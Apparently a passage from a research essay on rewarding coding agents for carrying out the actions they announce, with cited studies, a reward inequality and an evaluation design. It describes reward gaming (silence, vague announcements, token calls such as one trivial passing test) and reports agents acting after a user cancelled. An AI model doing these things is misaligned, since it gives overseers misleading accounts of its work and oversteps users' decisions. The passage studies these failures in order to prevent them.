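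*Answer-Consistent Chain-of-thought Reinforcement Learning For Multi-modal Large Langauge Models* (2025) found that rewarding only correct answers to multiple-choice questions raised accuracy but made the answers agree less often with the reasoning before them. The researchers then kept the model's reasoning, shuffled the answer options and rewarded the model for reaching a consistent, correct answer. This restored the agreement and raised accuracy by 2.2 points on video questions and 1.5 on mathematics.

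An outcome grader can reward the wrong action. In *Calibration is the Bottleneck*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) examined tasks in which the user had left out a detail that the agent should have asked for. Some agents made the call with an invented value, such as `my_token`. The user supplied the real value in the next message, the agent recovered, and the grader passed the run because the final state was correct. For one model, xLAM-2-70b, the pass rate on these tasks was 66 percentage points higher than the share of tasks in which it ever asked for the missing detail.

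A grader can check for missing calls instead. *Encouraging Good Processes Without the Need for Good Answers* (2025) scored whether an agent's tool use was complete. On 925 trajectories, this score agreed with human labels 74.6% of the time, compared with 65.3% for a score based on the final answer. Such a grader could penalise a missing test run whether or not the agent had announced it.

### Predicting the next action

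In self-prediction training, a developer pauses an agent, asks what it will do next, and compares the answer with what it does. The model then trains on the correct answers.

Models seem able to learn to predict their own simple behaviour. According to *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), Binder and colleagues found that models trained to predict their own behaviour did so better than other models trained to predict that same behaviour. In *Me, Myself, and π* (2026), researchers trained Qwen3-8B to start its answers with assigned words. It could then predict its first and second words without any training on questions about itself, although the researchers restricted its predictions to the 50 possible words.

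Predictions about broader habits are much less accurate. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, asked 12 models how they would behave in nine kinds of test. When the models saw only a description of the situation, their predictions had a correlation of 0.04 with their measured behaviour. Showing them the exact test questions raised this to 0.24, but the same models' predictions about "capable AI agents in general" did at least as well, at 0.28.

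Blandfort and Pawar also trained four models on records of their own behaviour. The models learned to predict that behaviour, but the training also changed it, so some predictions described how the models had behaved before training. The skill didn't transfer broadly to other tests or from single responses to general habits.

Predicting the next call is closer to the simple case. In the grid experiment by Okcu and colleagues, the model's choice of move was usually settled well before the model stated it, so the information needed for a prediction was probably available. But a model could correctly predict that it will end its turn without running the tests, and then do so. A harness might use that prediction to intervene, but the model would need other training to run the tests itself.

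### Putting the announcement inside the call

A developer could also train a model to write its announcement as part of the tool call:

```
run_command(
    note = "Running the tests to check the login fix",
    command = "npm test"
)
```

The application displays the note as it arrives, and the harness runs the command once the call is complete. If generation stops after the note, the harness receives an incomplete call and can treat it as an error. Making the note compulsory would also bring coverage to 100%, but the user could interrupt in time only if the harness paused before consequential commands.

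This format hasn't been tested as a way to stop models from announcing actions they don't perform. The model could still write "I'll run the tests" as ordinary text and stop, or write a note that doesn't match the command. In Cartagena and Teixeira's study, models sometimes refused a request in text while making the call they were refusing to make, so placing text and action together doesn't guarantee that they agree.

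*Alpamayo-R1* (2025) supports the same conclusion. Its driving model learned to produce its reasoning and the car's path as one sequence of tokens, but after training on examples, the reasoning and path had a consistency score of only 0.62 out of 1.

### Rewarding a match

The Alpamayo researchers then added a reward for consistency. Software converted each path into simple manoeuvres, such as braking gently or steering left, and compared them with the behaviour described in the reasoning. The reward was 1 if both speed and steering matched, and 0 if either didn't or if the software couldn't recognise any intended behaviour in the text.

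| Training | Reasoning grade, out of 5 | Consistency | Path error | Close encounters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Examples only | 3.1 | 0.62 | 2.12 m | 6.9% |
| Plus reward for good reasoning | 4.5 | 0.53 | 2.19 m | 5.8% |
| Plus reward for consistency | 4.5 | 0.85 | 1.92 m | 6.2% |
| Plus reward for safety | 4.4 | 0.83 | 1.94 m | 3.7% |

Rewarding only the reasoning made it read better but match the driving less. The consistency reward more than reversed that loss. Some of the gain might come from wording that was easier for the software to recognise, but the path error also fell, which a change of wording can't explain.

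One example closely resembles announcing an action without performing it. Before the reinforcement learning, the model's reasoning described stopping at an intersection and then accelerating, but the planned path included only the stop. Afterwards, the path also included the acceleration.

A coding agent would be harder to train this way. The driving model chose from a short list of manoeuvres and always had to produce a path, whereas a coding agent can announce almost anything, say nothing or end its turn. Matching free text to tool calls requires either rules or a judge, and either can get the match wrong.

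*CLARity* (2025) tried a consistency reward based on fixed text patterns. Accuracy on the validation questions dropped by 11.4%, and the model wrote shorter responses that matched the patterns. A language model can judge more varied wording, but Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found theirs too lenient: it accepted 67% of 99 sampled claims about completed work, while a person reading the same logs accepted 36%. A similarly lenient judge would reward many announcements that the agent hadn't carried out.

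### How a model could game the reward

Suppose a reward subtracts *c* for each unperformed announcement and adds *b* for each announcement made. If the agent follows through with probability *p*, announcing an action improves its expected score only when:

*b* > (1 − *p*) × *c*

With no bonus, silence always scores at least as well as announcing an action. At a follow-through rate of 95% and a penalty of 1, the bonus must exceed 0.05 to make an announcement worthwhile. A much larger bonus would encourage the agent to narrate everything.

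Models can drop text that doesn't affect their reward, as one did in *Improving Visual Reasoning with Iterative Evidence Refinement* (2026) when it produced empty reasoning sections. A model can also keep its promises better while acting less often. With a scheduler available, GPT-6.1 Sol left fewer promises unanchored than Tang and colleagues' open-weight models, but it backed only 34.8% of its responses with a suitable call, compared with 54.8% for those models. It often asked a question first, which may have been the right choice.

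A developer could remove the incentive for silence by starting training attempts from saved histories that already end with an announcement. The model would then learn only what to do next. In some of these histories, the announced action should be a mistake, or the model will learn to carry out whatever it announced. In Harmony, this method wouldn't correct a model that puts its announcements on the `final` channel, because the saved history already includes that choice.

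A model can also score well by stating its intentions vaguely. "I'll look into it" matches almost any tool call, while "I'll run the login tests" matches very few. The Alpamayo rule helps because unrecognisable intentions score no higher than ones the model doesn't carry out. For a coding agent, the matcher could require the intention to name both an action and its object, though this would also penalise some natural progress notes.

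The agent might also make a token call, such as announcing a test run and then running one trivial test that is sure to pass. *FrameThinker* (2025) describes a similar risk, that a model given a bonus for any action could repeat the same call while its reasoning became meaningless. The researchers made the bonus conditional and gave no reward to attempts whose actions didn't follow logically from the reasoning.

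Capping the bonus is only a partial solution. In *Learn the Ropes, Then Trust the Wins* (2025), the reward is 1 for success and −1 for failure, and each step with a valid tool call adds 0.1, up to a total bonus of 1. Ten pointless calls can raise the reward for a failed attempt from −1 to 0. That is still below the reward for success, but when the model is likely to fail anyway, pointless calls still increase its reward.

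Finally, an agent could carry out a plan even when its context shows that the plan is bad. In Wei and colleagues' tests without a cancellation policy, Qwen3.5-9B still performed an action in 69% of runs after the requester cancelled it, often acknowledging the cancellation first. A matching reward did not cause this, but a simple one would score every such action as matching the stated intention.

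Zhang, Popa and colleagues (2026) suggest a better way to close the gap between plan and action in *PIVOT*. Their system scores a run on task failure, departures from the plan and the number of tool calls. When evidence contradicts a step, it keeps the sound part of the plan and rewrites the rest. It works at run time, without training, and improved on an ordinary tool loop in all 15 combinations of model and benchmark. A training reward could likewise compare actions with the latest stated plan, as long as the agent revised the plan before acting. Otherwise, the agent could rewrite the plan afterwards to fit whatever it had done.

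### Whether to penalise announcements

The simplest policy would be to penalise announcements themselves. An agent that doesn't write "I'll now run the tests" can't mislead anyone by writing it and then not running them, and in an unattended run there may be nobody to read the announcement. A product can work without preambles from the main model, as GPT-5-Codex does by having a separate summariser write the updates.

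Users need advance notice to stop a mistake. They can intervene if they read "Next, I'll delete the 40 accounts with paid invoices", but a report of the deletion comes too late. Final reports also leave out most of the work. In Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's sessions, they covered only about one action in 11.

Penalising the agent for saying it will run the tests wouldn't make it run them, either. It could stop without saying anything, leaving the user and any check for broken promises with less evidence that something was wrong.

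It makes more sense to penalise an agent for ending its turn while there is still work it is authorised and able to do, whether or not it announced that work. The agent then can't avoid the penalty by leaving out the announcement. The reward in *IACM-RL* (2026) has some of this structure. It halves the score of a text-only answer when the request called for a tool, and gives −1 for a tool call when the agent should have asked a question. A developer who wants fewer announcements in unattended runs can ask for that in the prompt, which is easier to reverse than training.

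### A test of success

A convincing evaluation would compare the original model with three versions given equal amounts of training, one on outcomes alone, one on repaired examples and one with a matching reward. It would measure each model's follow-through, coverage, task success and share of turns cut short in four settings.

1. **Held-out tools.** A model trained with shell and file-editing tools would work with calendars and databases. Some tools should have names unlike the words in a natural announcement, so that copying a keyword isn't enough.
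2. **Long runs.** Tasks should need at least 200 steps, with no simulated user to say "go ahead." An 80% chance of detecting a fall from 0.1% to 0.05% per step requires about 47,000 steps per model, or 235 runs of 200 steps, if steps are independent.
3. **An unfamiliar harness.** It should use a different call format and send no reminders after a text-only response. Developers should test each model family separately, because Zhao and colleagues found that the same automatic retry raised accuracy by up to 11.5 points in one family and lowered it by 21.0 in another.
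4. **Changes of plan.** The agent should face matched cases that begin with the same announcement but call for different responses.

For the last setting, the announcement might be "I'll upgrade the library":

| What happens next | Correct response |
|---|---|
| The release notes show no problem | Upgrade |
| The release notes show that the upgrade breaks the application | Cancel and explain why |
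| A colleague claims, without evidence, that it will break | Check before deciding |
| The user cancels the upgrade | Don't upgrade |

A model that always follows through would pass the first case and fail the others. Wei and colleagues' results show why a single score isn't enough. Without a policy, two larger models dropped promises in response to a direct message from a peer in 83% and 89% of runs, while smaller models tended to carry out promises even after a valid cancellation.

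People who don't know which model produced each trajectory should label a sample, because a model may have learned to satisfy the software that calculated its reward. Follow-through should rise in all four settings without a fall in coverage or task success, and fewer turns should end early. The pattern of any other result would help identify what went wrong:

| Alongside higher follow-through | Likely explanation |
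|---|---|
| Coverage falls | The model has become silent |
| Announcements become less specific | It has learned vague wording |
| Calls increase but task success doesn't | It is making token calls |
| It carries out more cancelled or harmful plans | It has learned to follow through regardless |
| The gain disappears with new tools or a new harness | It has learned the training set-up |
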